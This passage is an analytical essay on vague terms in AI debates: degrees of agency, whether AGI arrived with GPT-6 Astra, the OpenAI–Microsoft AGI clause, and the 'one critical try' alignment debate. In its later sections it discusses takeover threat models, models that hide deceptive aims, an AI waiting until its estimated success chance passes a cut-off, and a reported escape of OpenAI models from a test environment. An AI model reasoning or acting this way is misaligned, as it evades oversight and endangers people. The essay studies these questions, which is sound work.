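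A time horizon measures how difficult a task a system can do, and METR stresses that it does not show how long the system can act alone. AI agents are typically several times faster than people at the tasks they complete, so a model with a one-week horizon might need only a day for a task that takes a person a week. Two models with that horizon would have very different levels of autonomy on Feng and colleagues' scale if one had to ask for approval at every step and the other did not. The horizon is at best a proxy for one dimension of agency, Dung's planning dimension, and only in a few technical fields.

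### Thin and demanding senses of "agent"

Critics of arguments about AI risk sometimes complain that these arguments switch between two senses of "agent". In the thin sense, an agent is anything that can model its surroundings, make a plan and carry it out. In a more demanding sense, an agent can also act on many kinds of things, including other agents, and keep adjusting its behavior in light of goals it represents to itself. For example, someone might argue that agents pursue their own goals and resist interference, that an AI system is an agent because it plans and carries out tasks, and that it will therefore pursue its own goals and resist interference. The first premise is plausible only in the demanding sense, but planning and carrying out tasks shows only that the system is an agent in the thin sense.

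An argument that shifts between a thin and a demanding sense of "agent" is ambiguous, and a theory of vagueness does not fix that. A system may clearly be an agent in the thin sense and clearly not one in the demanding sense, so the argument need not involve a borderline case. Drawing a sharp boundary for each sense would not improve it. The argument needs to use one sense throughout or avoid the word.

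The complaint is fair against arguments that rest on the word "agent", but less damaging to those that, like Dung's, name the capacities they rely on. A system without goals will not systematically seek power. One that cannot start work by itself, or that depends on people to act for it, will have difficulty continuing to work against them once they notice. Disempowering humanity would probably also take long-term planning. It is unclear how intentionality, which is not among these four dimensions, affects the danger. A system that can revise its own goals may be harder to predict, or it may be less inclined to seek power. Dung adds that low autonomy and efficacy do not make a system safe, since people could use it to do harm or it could deceive them. Restated this way, the argument no longer equivocates, but it still needs evidence that systems with these capacities would seek power, and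 Dung grants that this is controversial.

The slide can also go the other way. Someone might conclude that AI systems pose no danger of their own because they lack "genuine" agency in the sense of Formosa and colleagues, who require an agent to shape its own engagement with the world. A system that falls short of this standard may still be able to plan for days and change files without permission. Different senses of agency can also lead to very different views about safeguards. Van Lier and Muñoz-Gil would keep fail-safes on systems that are merely agent-like and trust agents like us to act unsupervised, whereas people who worry about AI agents usually want the most safeguards for the systems with the most agency.

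### Clear cases and partial comparisons

A dimensional account still gives clear answers in many cases. On all of these accounts, a healthy adult human is an agent and a grain of sand tossed about by a current is not. Dung accepts that there are probably borderline cases but holds that any useful account must classify most beings clearly.

Giving a chat model tools increases its agency, because it raises the model's efficacy without reducing any other aspect of agency. Letting it work unsupervised for days raises its efficacy again and, arguably, its autonomy. The last three systems in the series therefore have a clear order, even though the whole series does not. The first and last of these three can do very different things, although no single added command or minute of unsupervised work accounts for the difference.

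Many practical questions can be answered without an overall judgment about agency. A hospital that wants to prevent software from altering patient records unsupervised has to consider the software's efficacy and the user's role. It can draw a line, for example by requiring a nurse to approve every change, without deciding whether the software acts for reasons or is more of an agent than a bacterium.

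## Whether artificial general intelligence has arrived

On 3 September 2026 OpenAI released a model called GPT-6 Astra, and its president, Greg Brockman, told reporters that he personally believed the company had reached artificial general intelligence (AGI). *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (Fried, 2026) reports that he left users to decide whether Astra qualified. Journalists compared his statement with two different OpenAI definitions of AGI. *OpenAI rolls out GPT-6 Astra, and Greg Brockman says AGI has arrived* (Constantin, 2026) uses AI that is "generally smarter than humans", while *Welcome to the AGI era* (Franzen, 2026) uses the definition in the company's charter, "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". A system could meet the first definition and fail the second if, for example, it were smarter than people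 at almost everything but acted only when asked.

Writers have drawn different conclusions from the vagueness of the term "artificial general intelligence" (AGI). Some argue that AGI is here even though there was no exact point at which it arrived, others that it is not a milestone at all, and others that people should stop using the term.

### Reasoning from clear cases

In a February 2026 commentary in *Nature*, University of California San Diego researchers Eddy Keming Chen, Mikhail Belkin, Leon Bergen and David Danks, who work across philosophy, linguistics and computer science, argued that AGI has arrived. According to Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*, they grant that there is no "bright line" test for general intelligence and that "any exact threshold is inevitably arbitrary". But people can recognise clear cases without knowing where the boundary lies. Humans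 have general intelligence, and a pocket calculator lacks it even though it calculates better than any human. Chen and colleagues therefore try to show that today's large language models fall on the same side of the boundary as humans.

By a common informal definition, artificial general intelligence is a system that can do almost all the cognitive tasks a human can do. Such a system needs breadth (ability in many fields) and depth (strong performance within them). It does not have to be perfect or master every subject, since no person meets that standard, and it does not have to work as a brain does or surpass human minds.

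Johnson explains in an article for the university that the four researchers sort the evidence into tiers. A system at the Turing-test level can read, write and hold an adequate conversation. In March 2025 other researchers at the university found that judges took the model GPT-4.5 for the human 73% of the time, more often than they picked the actual humans. A system at the expert level wins gold medals at academic olympiads and solves doctoral-level problems in several fields. The superhuman tier requires revolutionary scientific breakthroughs, which few people ever make. In February the four judged that the best models had met the first two tiers. Because people credit one another with general intelligence on much weaker evidence, the four conclude that the models have it too.

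This is a reasonable way to handle a vague word. Someone who doesn't know how few grains make a heap can still see that 10,000 do, and Chen and colleagues avoid the arbitrary-line inference because they never need a line. But clear cases help with a new case only if we know which features matter, and the clear cases don't settle that. A trout is clearly a fish and a robin clearly is not, but that doesn't settle whether a whale is a fish. Whales have fins like trout and lungs like robins, so we must first decide whether fins or lungs count. Humans differ from calculators in the breadth of their abilities, but they also have goals, bodies and a childhood. Much of the dispute about the commentary is over which of these differences matter.

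An older essay with the same conclusion, Noema's *Artificial General Intelligence Is Already Here*, compares language models to the ENIAC of 1945, the first general-purpose electronic computer, which was already general though vastly worse than modern computers. The comparison is of limited help, because whether a machine can run any program is close to a yes-or-no matter, while the breadth of a mind comes in degrees.

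### What general intelligence requires

Chen and colleagues accept that the models of early 2026 did not form independent goals, and that even AI agents typically acted only when a user gave them a task. They argue that intelligence does not require autonomy, since an Oracle of Delphi that answered accurately, but only when asked, would still be intelligent.

In the discussion on Daily Nous, Will Conner suggests a rival condition, that a generally intelligent system may have to carry knowledge from one domain to another, form new goals in new situations and pursue them adaptively. Some accounts of agency also require new goals, so a system that is not an agent in their sense would then not be generally intelligent. Conner does not insist that the proposal is right, but he objects that the commentary dismisses it in a few sentences. He argues that the commentary's oracle example shows at most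 that something can be intelligent without goals, not that it can be generally intelligent without them. He makes the same complaint about its examples of a bodiless alien who talks to us by radio and a brain kept alive in a vat. However, he goes too far in saying that language models could then never qualify, because it is unclear whether the subtasks that an AI agent sets itself are new goals.

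*Turing cycles* (2026), a blog reply, objects that the commentary slips from "general intelligence" to "AGI". The difference matters because the charter's definition requires an AGI to be "highly autonomous", so the oracle would not be one, however intelligent it was.

Another participant in the discussion, Daniel Story, thinks the commentary's standard shifts. If AGI means doing almost all the cognitive tasks that humans do, the standard is human by definition, so it is odd to accuse people who ask for bodily skills of "an anthropocentric bias". Chen and colleagues could reply that moving a hand is not a cognitive task, or that "almost all" leaves room for exceptions. With either reply, their conclusion would depend on how we count tasks.

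Tim Maudlin objects that output alone, however good, could not persuade him that a machine is intelligent. In principle, a big enough look-up table, with a stored reply to everything anyone could type, would pass any written test, but nobody would call it intelligent. When we judge other people intelligent, we rely partly on knowing that they are people, who probably arrive at their answers much as we do. A shopper can usually recognise fruit at a glance, but not if she knows that someone has been making things that only look like fruit.

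The table shows that intelligent behaviour does not guarantee intelligence, but we can learn much less from it about actual models. As Maudlin grants, such a table would have to be larger than the visible universe, so the models must produce their answers in some other way. He still thinks they are unintelligent, but that is the point in dispute, and the table does not establish it.

Elisa Freschi notes that a child learns a language from a tiny fraction of the data that a model needs, which suggests to her that the child recognises patterns while the model relies on the quantity of data. Chen and colleagues reply that a chess master who took ten years to reach that level plays as well as one who took a single year. Their reply works if intelligence consists in what a system can already do, but not if it consists in learning new things quickly, which is roughly how the AI researcher François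 Chollet defines AGI.

Kenny Easwaran questions whether humans are a clear case of general intelligence, as the commentary's argument requires. The commentary sets aside the view that not even humans have general intelligence as too remote from most discussion of AI, but Easwaran is not convinced that Alan Turing would have assumed that they do. Still, most people who talk about AGI mean something like the range of human abilities, so the assumption is fair for the debate the commentary joins. Martin Peterson, another philosopher in the discussion, finds the commentary convincing on the whole.

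### Whether anything changes when AGI arrives

Brockman's statement resembles a scenario that Narayanan and Kapoor imagined in 2025, when some commentators were calling OpenAI's model o3 a kind of AGI. They wrote that if a company declared it had built AGI, on any definition, this would have no implications for businesses, policymakers or safety. They give two main reasons, only one of which concerns vagueness.

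The first reason is that nobody could observe the arrival of AGI. Narayanan and Kapoor find a flaw in each of the three common kinds of definition:

- Definitions by effect, such as the one in OpenAI's charter, describe the state of the world and not only the AI system. Whether AI outperforms medical researchers depends partly on whether people let it run large experiments on patients.
- Definitions by inner workings, such as a causal understanding of the world, are hard to test, because researchers cannot easily observe what goes on inside a model.
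- Definitions by behaviour usually come down to benchmarks, which are standard sets of test questions. Developers can build systems that do well on them without being useful.

They conclude that people could recognise AGI only in retrospect. Even if that is true, AGI could still matter a great deal.

The second reason is that new technology spreads slowly. Companies have to develop products, train workers and reorganise, and governments have to make laws. Growth in the Industrial Revolution averaged less than 3% a year and was remarkable because it lasted for decades.

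The prediction that AGI will have no immediate impact depends on how quickly companies adopt it, which is an empirical matter, and not on whether the term is vague. If everybody agreed on an exact definition of AGI, such as a pass mark on a fixed list of exams, companies would still need years to reorganise, and the prediction would be just as plausible. If the word stayed vague but companies could put any new system to full use within weeks, AGI might transform the economy in a year, although nobody could say on which day it had arrived. Narayanan and Kapoor would be making the no-threshold inference only if they treated the lack of a visible moment as a reason in itself to think AGI unimportant. They come close when they write of a "presumed tipping point that we arbitrarily designate as AGI", but their argument there is that companies have commercial reasons to keep AI under supervision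 and that regulators can strengthen those reasons.

The empirical claim that AI will spread slowly is plausible but far from certain. The evidence comes from electricity, computing and the internet, which could not do any of the work of their own adoption, whereas AI may be able to do some of it. According to Franzen, Astra operates ordinary programs much as a person does, so developers don't need to build a special connection to each one. That removes one cause of delay, but others remain, such as training and law. In 2025 Narayanan and Kapoor pointed out that nobody had yet released a useful agent for booking travel. In the launch video that Fried describes, Astra booked a tennis court while it formatted a legal contract and built a game. A demonstration is not evidence of widespread use, but the gap between what AI can do and what it is useful for seems to be narrowing.

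A capable enough AI system can sometimes get more access than people meant it to have, so Narayanan and Kapoor are only partly right that a system's power depends on what people let it do. In July 2026, OpenAI models escaped from a closed test environment and then attacked another company's platform, although nobody had decided to give them that power.

Narayanan and Kapoor concede that they could be wrong about recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems at ever greater speed. They want early warning systems for it because it could cause sudden changes. But they say that definitions of AGI do not capture it, and that either could arrive long before the other. So they allow that some thresholds might matter, but deny that AGI is one of them.

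### A word that worked from a distance

Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher who once sat on OpenAI's board, thinks the term "artificial general intelligence" (AGI) used to be helpful. People coined it in the early 2000s to contrast general systems with the narrow ones of the time, each of which did a single thing, such as recognising postcodes or detecting card fraud. No existing system came near any definition of AGI, so it hardly mattered which one a speaker had in mind. Toner calls AGI a "fuzzy cloud", which is good enough to point at from far away. In 2026, she argues, the best AI systems are inside the cloud, because they meet some people's definitions and fall well short of others'.

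A supervaluationist could say that "this is not AGI" was plainly true of a fraud detector from 2003, which is not AGI on any of the definitions. The sentence is true of a current model on some definitions and false on others. Similarly, if the acceptable minimum sizes for a heap are 40, 50 and 60 grains, then 45 grains count as a heap on the first but not on the other two.

The sizes of heaps lie on a single scale, so whatever counts as a heap on the strictest standard counts as one on all the others. But AI is "jagged", far better than people at some things and far worse at others, so a system can be well past one definition of AGI and nowhere near another. If AI had improved evenly, say from the level of a mouse to that of a chimpanzee and then a human, systems might have met the various definitions at about the same time.

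The definitions that Toner collects are also about different things. Google DeepMind's requires AI to be at least as capable as humans at most cognitive tasks, while its co-founder Demis Hassabis asks for *all* the cognitive capabilities of humans. Chollet's is about learning new skills efficiently, the charter's is about jobs, and an early one by Pennachin and Goertzel includes the system's own worries and feelings. People who use different definitions may therefore mean different things by "AGI", so the term is ambiguous as well as vague.

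People arguing about whether artificial general intelligence has arrived can say which definition they mean, but borderline cases will remain. One definition requires AI to outperform humans at "most economically valuable work". Suppose that AI outperformed people in jobs that account for 40% of working hours and 55% of wages. It would meet the definition if we measure work by pay, but not if we measure it by hours. The definition also leaves open whether AI must beat the average worker or the best one, and in some jobs, such as teaching, it may be unclear who does better.

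OpenAI's launch of GPT-6 Astra did little to settle whether AGI had arrived. TechRepublic's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Astra as Brockman Says the ‘AGI Era’ Has Arrived* notes that the launch materials left out GDPval, OpenAI's benchmark for economically valuable work. The technology writer M.G. Siegler concluded in *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour* (2026) that AGI had become a marketing term.

Toner does not infer from the fuzziness that nothing important will change. She recommends that people who expect a great change name the particular development they think will cause it and explain why. Her examples include AI that does all AI research by itself, AI as adaptable as humans, and AI that no longer needs people to supply its energy and chips. Some of these have borderline cases too, especially "as adaptable as humans", but each is specific enough that a listener would know what to watch for.

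Astra's release supports her advice, because OpenAI's precautions did not depend on whether the model was AGI. OpenAI had judged that Astra could reach the level of cyberattack capability that its safety policy calls "critical". It therefore slowed the release to add more safety tests and limited the strongest cyber capabilities to a small group of trusted testers, as Fried reports.

### A contract that depended on the word

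From 2019 to April 2026, a great deal of money depended on whether OpenAI had reached AGI. When Microsoft invested in OpenAI in July 2019, OpenAI planned to license some "pre-AGI technologies" to it, which would keep AGI itself out of the deal. *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (Willison, 2026) follows the arrangement from then until its end. The contract later became public in the trial between Elon Musk and Sam Altman. According to Techyes' *Microsoft and OpenAI’s definition of AGI was just revealed*, it defined AGI in almost the same words as OpenAI's charter.

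Such a definition may be good enough for a mission statement, but a contract requires someone to decide whether it has been met. Until October 2025, OpenAI alone could make that decision, and a declaration that AGI had arrived could have ended or changed Microsoft's rights. Microsoft worried that OpenAI would declare AGI too early, according to Fortune (2025).

OpenAI and Microsoft also set a numerical threshold for AGI. In December 2024, the news site The Information reported that under an undisclosed 2023 agreement, OpenAI would have achieved AGI only when its systems could generate the maximum profits due to its earliest investors, including Microsoft. Documents OpenAI had given to investors put that total at about $100 billion.

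Profit is a poor proxy for general intelligence. A company can make enormous profits from a narrow product, and a very general system may earn little if competitors sell similar ones cheaply. The profit target made more sense as protection for Microsoft, which would not lose its rights before OpenAI's technology could repay its investment. The Decoder pointed out that OpenAI was making a loss and did not expect an annual profit until 2029, so the target could be many years away. Applying the target still required judgement, because the test was whether the systems *could* earn the money, not whether they had.

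In August 2025 Altman called AGI "not a super useful term", as The Decoder recalls, but that October the two companies signed a new agreement that still relied on it. If OpenAI declared AGI, an independent panel of experts would have to verify the declaration. Microsoft (2025) set out what depended on this:

- OpenAI would pay Microsoft a share of its revenue until the panel verified AGI.
- Microsoft would keep its rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods until the panel verified AGI or until 2030, whichever came first.
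- Microsoft's licence would stay exclusive until AGI, and so would its right to host OpenAI's programming interface.

Microsoft's rights to models and products, however, would run through 2032 in any case, and now included models built after AGI.

With an expert panel, borderline cases are decided by people who gain nothing from the answer, though the panel cannot make a vague word precise. Courts do something similar when they ask a jury whether a driver took reasonable care. The contract had its own definition of AGI, so the experts would not have had to choose among rival definitions. In a joint statement in February 2026, Microsoft and OpenAI confirmed that the definition and the process remained the same.

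Two months later the two companies gave up both. Under the amended agreement of 27 April, OpenAI's payments continue through 2030 "independent of OpenAI's technology progress", up to a fixed total, and Microsoft's licence runs through 2032 but is no longer exclusive (Microsoft, 2026). Willison reads the quoted words as the end of the AGI clause, and The Decoder also reported that the clause was gone. In September, a reporter asked Brockman at a briefing whether OpenAI was formally declaring AGI. He replied that the term no longer triggered anything in a contract and called it a "mission concept or spiritual concept", according to a report in The New Stack quoted by Siegler.

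OpenAI and Microsoft still needed a cutoff, so they replaced a vague one, the arrival of AGI, with dates. The year 2030 is arbitrary, since 2029 or 2031 would have worked about as well, but nobody will dispute whether it has come. In 2019 OpenAI intended to keep AGI out of the deal, which a date cannot do. Microsoft's licence covers the models that OpenAI builds through 2032, whether or not anyone calls them AGI.

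## One critical try or a series of small steps

Alignment is the work of making an AI system pursue what its developers, or people in general, want it to pursue. Developers do much of this work by trial and error. They train a model, test it, find that it lies or cheats in some situations, and train it again. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that has long warned about advanced AI, think this approach will fail for a superintelligence, an AI far better than people at nearly every mental task. In their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they argue that a superintelligence built with today's methods would kill everyone. One of their main reasons is that people would get only one chance to align it.

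Many critics answer that AI improves in small steps, so developers will have many chances. That answer could rest on evidence about AI or on the step premise, the claim that one tiny change never makes the difference.

### Before and after

In *A Closer Look at Before and After*, an online supplement to the book, Yudkowsky and Soares divide the development of AI into two periods. In the Before period, no AI system can kill everyone or stop people from changing its goals. In the After period, some system or group of systems could do so if it preferred. Developers can test their methods safely only in the Before period, but the methods have to work in the After period. The critical try is the first time anyone runs a system that can take over, when nobody could survive an alignment failure and correct it.

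Suppose a country is thinking of making Bob its dictator. It could first let him play dictator of a small town and watch whether he abuses his power. This is a poor test, because Bob knows that the townspeople are watching and can still refuse him the real position. He would face a very different temptation if he commanded an army that could intimidate parliament. Cold Takes' *High-level hopes for AI alignment* calls a similar difficulty the King Lear problem, after the king who had to decide how much power to give each daughter while he still held all of it.

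Developers could try to fool an AI into believing that it has a real opportunity to take over. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that this works only on an AI dumb enough to be fooled, and that being told about a weapon differs from building one and understanding it in detail. Researchers could also study an AI's internal workings and predict what it would do with a real opportunity. But the prediction would depend on a theory of how the AI thinks, and the critical try would be the first real check on that theory. The AI may also change a great deal on the way to superintelligence. If it builds smarter successors, their workings may differ from those researchers studied. A plan for several superintelligences to police one another would also, as a whole, have to work the first time.

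Yudkowsky and Soares compare the situation to relying on Newton's mechanics. Its predictions were superb, and one of the few signs of trouble was a small discrepancy in Mercury's orbit. But anyone who used it to send a package to another star at close to the speed of light would have failed. Yudkowsky and Soares imagine aliens who offer Earth great wealth for such a delivery but will destroy the planet if it fails, and a regulator who has to refuse permission because of the discrepancy in Mercury's orbit.

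The example also helps their critics, because the error in Newton's laws grows gradually with speed, with no threshold at which the laws fail. The true momentum of an object exceeds Newton's figure by 0.5% at a tenth of the speed of light, by 15% at half of it and by 129% at nine-tenths. The aliens' bargain is so dangerous because only one delivery counts. Engineers who could send faster and faster probes would see the error grow and could correct for it.

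The argument can hold even if AI improves gradually. A defender of the book imagines a ruler who says that his general can never stage a coup, because he gives the general only one new soldier a day. The ruler is making the no-threshold inference, concluding that a coup will never be possible because no single soldier makes it possible. There may be no exact number of soldiers at which a coup becomes possible, but a general with fifty thousand soldiers can do things that a general with ten cannot, and his good behaviour with ten is weak evidence of what he will do with fifty thousand. Anyone who argues that there can be no before and after just because AI improves gradually is making the same mistake.

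### Barak's chain of models

Boaz Barak, a computer scientist who works on alignment at OpenAI, wrote one of the most detailed replies. *What the discontinuity is, if not FOOM?* quotes a passage in which he says that the book assumes a sharp threshold between superintelligent AI and everything before it. He expects a long series of models, each somewhat more capable than the last. There would then be many Bobs, with an early one doing the work of an intern and a later one managing a team. Later still, a Bob might really be the mayor of a town and then govern a province, long before anyone made one dictator of the world.

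Barak allows that some of these models may not be well aligned. He thinks that if alignment methods fail, the failures will be visible and grow, from a leak of private data to serious accidents, well before any failure could kill everyone. For developers to see nothing, some model would have to care only about taking over the world, regard later models as its allies, and wait several generations for one that could succeed. It would also have to hide its intentions perfectly while still making mistakes at everything else. Barak grants that this is logically possible but finds it highly unlikely. He is more worried that people will see the failures, have many chances to deal with them, and still not do so.

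A simplified version of his view looks like a heap argument:

1. Current methods of aligning models work well enough on model 1, which cannot take over.
2. If the methods work on one model, then, with the corrections that developers make along the way, they work on the next, which is only slightly more capable.
3. Therefore they work on model N, which can take over.

A sorites needs a last item to which the word clearly does not apply. Nobody knows whether alignment methods will fail on model N, so this argument is not a sorites. Premise 2 gets its appeal from experience with engineering, not from the meaning of a vague word, and it could be true. A participant in the discussion of Barak's review noted that a machine built in America usually works in Australia, even though no one has tested it there.

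Premise 2 could also be false even if every step is tiny. A bridge that can carry a 20-tonne lorry can almost certainly carry one that weighs a kilogram more. But every bridge collapses under some load, and this has nothing to do with vagueness. Small increases in load help the engineers only if the bridge sags or cracks before it falls. Barak similarly thinks that AI systems will show warning signs before they fail disastrously, a claim that evidence about AI could support or undermine.

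Barak comes closer to an argument from vagueness when he says that nobody has defined "takeover" well. He asks whether taking over the United States would count, or North Korea, or a company that then slowly gains power. These are good borderline cases, but they don't show that the clear cases are unimportant. An AI that runs one failing company clearly has not taken over the world, and an AI that could kill everyone and stop all resistance clearly could take it over. Barak himself accepts that if AI systems deep in the world's infrastructure all turned malicious at once, they could cause extinction. He can therefore accept that there is an After, but he needs to show that people will learn enough Before.

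### What a hundred steps do to a 99% chance

Suppose methods that work on one model have a 0.99 chance of working on the next, and that each step is independent of the others. The figure is invented, but it shows that high confidence in each step does not justify high confidence in a long series. The chance that the methods carry over all of ten steps is 0.99^10, or about 0.90. It falls to about 0.61 over fifty steps and about 0.37 over a hundred.

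On the degree theory of truth, a hundred conditionals that are each true to degree 0.99 guarantee nothing about the conclusion. With probabilities, the chance that all hundred steps succeed depends on how the failures are related. If the steps are independent, it is about 0.37. If the methods either survive all the steps or fail at all of them, perhaps because everything depends on one assumption, it is 0.99. If the failures never overlap, so that exactly one step must fail, it is 0. Someone who knows only that each step has a 0.99 chance of success cannot tell which of these is right.

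The calculation so far ignores that developers can correct their methods between steps, which is the point Barak cares about most. Suppose that when the methods fail on a new model, developers have some probability of noticing and repairing them in time. Then only the failures they miss or cannot repair in time break the chain.

| Chance of repairing a failure | Chance of getting through 100 steps |
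|---|---|
| 0 | 0.37 |
| 0.5 | 0.61 |
| 0.9 | 0.90 |
| 0.99 | 0.99 |

If developers correct nine failures in ten, the risk of an uncorrected failure at each step falls from one in a hundred to one in a thousand.

Yudkowsky and Soares argue that developers can repair a failure only if somebody survives it. Suppose that each model has a 1% chance of failing, that models 91 to 100 can take over, and that any failure among those ten is fatal. Even if developers repaired every failure on the first ninety, those repairs would not directly prevent a later failure, and the chance of getting through the last ten would be 0.99^10, or about 0.90. If they repaired nine in ten failures on the first ninety, the chance of getting through the whole series would be about 0.83.

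The first ninety models can still help indirectly. If developers learn enough from them to cut the chance of failure to one in a thousand per step, the chance of getting through the last ten rises to about 0.99. A powerful AI that really was on people's side might also help them survive a failure in a later model. But the step to model 91 may be unlike the ninety before it. Yudkowsky and Soares would say that a success rate measured among AIs with no chance of taking over is weak evidence about the first AI that has one. If success has only a 0.5 chance of carrying over at that step, the chance of getting through the whole series is at most 0.5, however good the other steps are.

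Both sides can misuse this kind of multiplication. In Zvi Mowshowitz's *More Reactions to If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus objects that the book's takeover story strings together many improbable events, so the whole story is very improbable. Mowshowitz replies that the AI in the story tries several routes at once and has backups, so it does not need every step to succeed. Developers who repair failures between models also have backups. Multiplying the chances is right only where a single failure is decisive, as it would be if a model that could take over were misaligned and people had no other defence.

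### What people can learn before the critical try

In *More Was Possible*, a 2025 review for the magazine Asterisk, Clara Collier went further than Barak, arguing that if AI progress is continuous, even if fairly fast, people will have more than one chance to align a superintelligence. She thought the book's argument needed a radical break between current AI and superintelligence, because only such a break would make studying current AI useless. She wrote that most researchers in the field expect enough continuity to do useful work now.

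Max Harms of MIRI replied in *Contra Collier on IABIED* that whether we get only one shot and whether our earlier work is relevant are separate questions. If there were time for only one attempt to deflect an asteroid headed for Earth, everything engineers already knew about spacecraft would still be relevant. Practice on weaker AI is valuable in the same way, but it is practice on a related and probably easier problem. According to Harms, Yudkowsky considers current work insufficient, not irrelevant.

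Harms is right that continuous progress does not give people a second critical try. A longer period before the critical try gives them more practice at aligning systems that cannot take over. Collier's inference would hold only if "shot" included this practice, but the book clearly uses the word more narrowly.

In her answer to Harms, Collier withdrew some of her language about how the book depends on an explosive rise in intelligence. But she argued that there is no particular level of intelligence at which takeover becomes possible, because it also depends on the world the AI is in. An AI that designs a deadly virus, for example, may still need long series of laboratory experiments to make it work. She expects a wide range of ability levels at which AI surpasses human experts but still could not take over by itself, and she thinks what happens in that range depends heavily on how people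 respond.

If takeover depends partly on the world's defences, the same model might be able to take over a badly defended world but not a well-defended one. Better computer security or faster vaccine production could then move the critical try to a later model and give people more time to learn. The critical try would still come unless defences kept improving as fast as AI did.

The philosopher William MacAskill made a related argument, which *What the discontinuity is, if not FOOM?* also quotes. He complained that the book jumps from current models to a strong superintelligence and skips the period that matters most, when AI is roughly as capable as people. He thinks the right questions to ask, in order, are whether people can align an AI slightly weaker than AGI, whether people and that AI can together align an AGI, and whether all of them can align something stronger. He expects the move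 from AI that can automate AI research to true superintelligence to take months or years, which would allow AI to do a great deal of work on alignment.

On MacAskill's picture, the problem gets harder at each step, but the team working on it gets better. The invented figure of 0.99 leaves out this reason for hope. The team's improvement also creates a danger, because the steps are no longer independent. If the first AI assistant only seems aligned, it can pass its goals to the next one or give bad advice about aligning it. One unnoticed early failure could then spoil all the later steps.

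In *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022), the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano accused Yudkowsky of conflating two claims. Christiano agrees that people have to get alignment right on the first critical try, but he rejects the claim that they can learn nothing about alignment from experiments and failures before then. He argues that researchers can already build small models of alignment failures, and can set standards for understanding an AI's internal workings that nobody yet meets. He also denies that alignment methods will have to survive a drastic jump in intelligence, because in the ways of building AI that he can foresee, developers would keep training the system while its intelligence gradually increases.

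Christiano thinks the single critical try mainly makes the problem harder for institutions. A company can build a valuable product without solving alignment, so nothing forces it to solve alignment before it is too late. Engineers have to change a bad bridge design because the bridges fall down, but a model trained with a bad alignment method may still sell very well.

Yudkowsky and Soares's supplement says that any lesson from Before reaches After only through an untested theory of how AI minds change in between, not that people can learn nothing. That is true, but it is also true of every prediction about conditions that nobody has yet observed, and it leaves open how good the theory might be. The positions in this debate are closer than the titles of the articles suggest. Collier and MacAskill both object more to the book's certainty than to its worry. Collier says she would accept that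 the risk of everyone dying is unacceptably high, and MacAskill asks how anyone can be so confident that all the work people might do, with AI's help, will fall short. Harms counts himself among several people at MIRI who are more optimistic than Yudkowsky.

Whether lessons carry over also depends on whether researchers can see the relevant failures. *Continuity Assumptions* points out that continuous progress implies intermediate systems, including early ones that try to deceive people but do it badly, and researchers could study those. But a participant in the discussion of Barak's review described a case in which this would not be enough. Suppose that every model above a certain level of ability can reliably hide its aims, and that takeover becomes possible only at a much higher level. Models between the two levels would exist, but researchers would not recognise them as deceptive. Researchers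 could study deception only in models below the lower level, which differ from the dangerous ones in the respect that matters because they are bad at hiding their aims.

Christiano answers that researchers can study deception in advance. If they fail to solve it, he says, everyone dies, but if they solve it, they can go on to study the other problems. Buck Shlegeris, another AI safety researcher, similarly wants to know whether the strange behaviour Yudkowsky expects from powerful AI would have shown up in weaker models if people had looked harder. Researchers would have to answer these questions by experiment, not by arguing from how small the steps are or how high the final stakes are.

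### What rises gradually

If progress is continuous, something must change gradually between a time when failures are harmless and a time when one failure is fatal. It is hard to see how the number of tries people get could fall gradually. One participant in the same discussion could not imagine an AI that would kill everyone only after people had failed to align it three times in a row.

The chance that a takeover attempt succeeds can vary by degrees. Suppose AI systems make repeated attempts, each with the same chance of success. If that chance is 1%, people will survive 99 attempts on average before a fatal one. At 10% they will survive nine, and at 50% they will survive one. At 95% they will almost never survive any. "Only one try" describes the high end of this scale, and no exact point separates it from having several tries.

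The book compares AI companies to people climbing a ladder in the dark. Each rung brings five times as much money, except the top one, which explodes and kills everyone, and nobody knows where the top is. Epistemicists similarly hold that "heap" has a sharp boundary that nobody can find. If the chance of a successful takeover rises by degrees, a better picture is a ladder whose rungs are each somewhat more likely to explode than the last. The climbers would still have an excellent reason to stop somewhere, even if no rung is the obvious place.

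A gradual rise in the chance of a successful takeover would produce gradual warnings only if AI systems made attempts while the chance was still low. Another participant imagined an AI whose estimate of its own chance rises by one percentage point a day, and which acts only when the estimate reaches a cut-off, say 23%. For 22 days developers see nothing wrong, and on day 23 the AI commits itself fully to a takeover. Its behaviour changes suddenly, without a jump in its abilities, because it follows a rule with a cut-off. An AI might have such a rule for ordinary reasons. For example, if it values a successful takeover at 100, a failed one at 0 and continued cooperation at 23, acting becomes worthwhile when its chance of success passes 23%.

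A careful company could try to trigger the attempt early. If it convinced the AI that its chances of success were five percentage points higher than they were, the AI would act on day 18, when its real chance was 18%. The company would then have an 82% chance of containing it and studying what happened. This experiment would be alarming, and the participant who proposed the example listed other problems. Even after a successful test, the company would need a way to stop the AI from acting when its chances were above the cut-off, and the participant had no idea how to do that.

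Barak objected that the example treats AI as a single being. In practice there would be many copies of many models from several companies, and even if all of them calculated correctly, some of those that tried to escape would get caught. If a thousand copies made slightly different estimates, scattered by up to five points in either direction, the boldest would act around day 18 without any trick. An AI might also take a poor chance early because it expected a stronger rival to replace it. Either kind of early attempt would give people a warning. But copies of one model have the same training and may well make the same mistakes, in which case a thousand of them may give little more warning than one.

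### Warnings and tests

In July 2026, OpenAI models escaped from a closed test environment and attacked another company's platform. This was the kind of warning Barak expects, a serious failure that people noticed well before any AI was able to take over.

Yudkowsky and Soares can point out that the environment was meant to contain the models and failed to. The incident is also evidence only about models that people caught. We cannot learn from it how many others, if any, behaved well because they expected to be caught, and none of the models involved had a real opportunity to take over the world.

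A warning improves the odds only if developers fix the cause, and they may fix only the symptom. One participant in the discussion of Barak's review predicted that companies would train models against the misbehaviour they observed while the models became more aware of their own situation. The observed rate of misbehaviour would then fall towards zero whether or not the underlying problem was fixed. Barak agrees that the effect of this awareness on tests is one of the harder things to study, but he still expects studying current models to be useful, even if it shows that the problem is getting worse.

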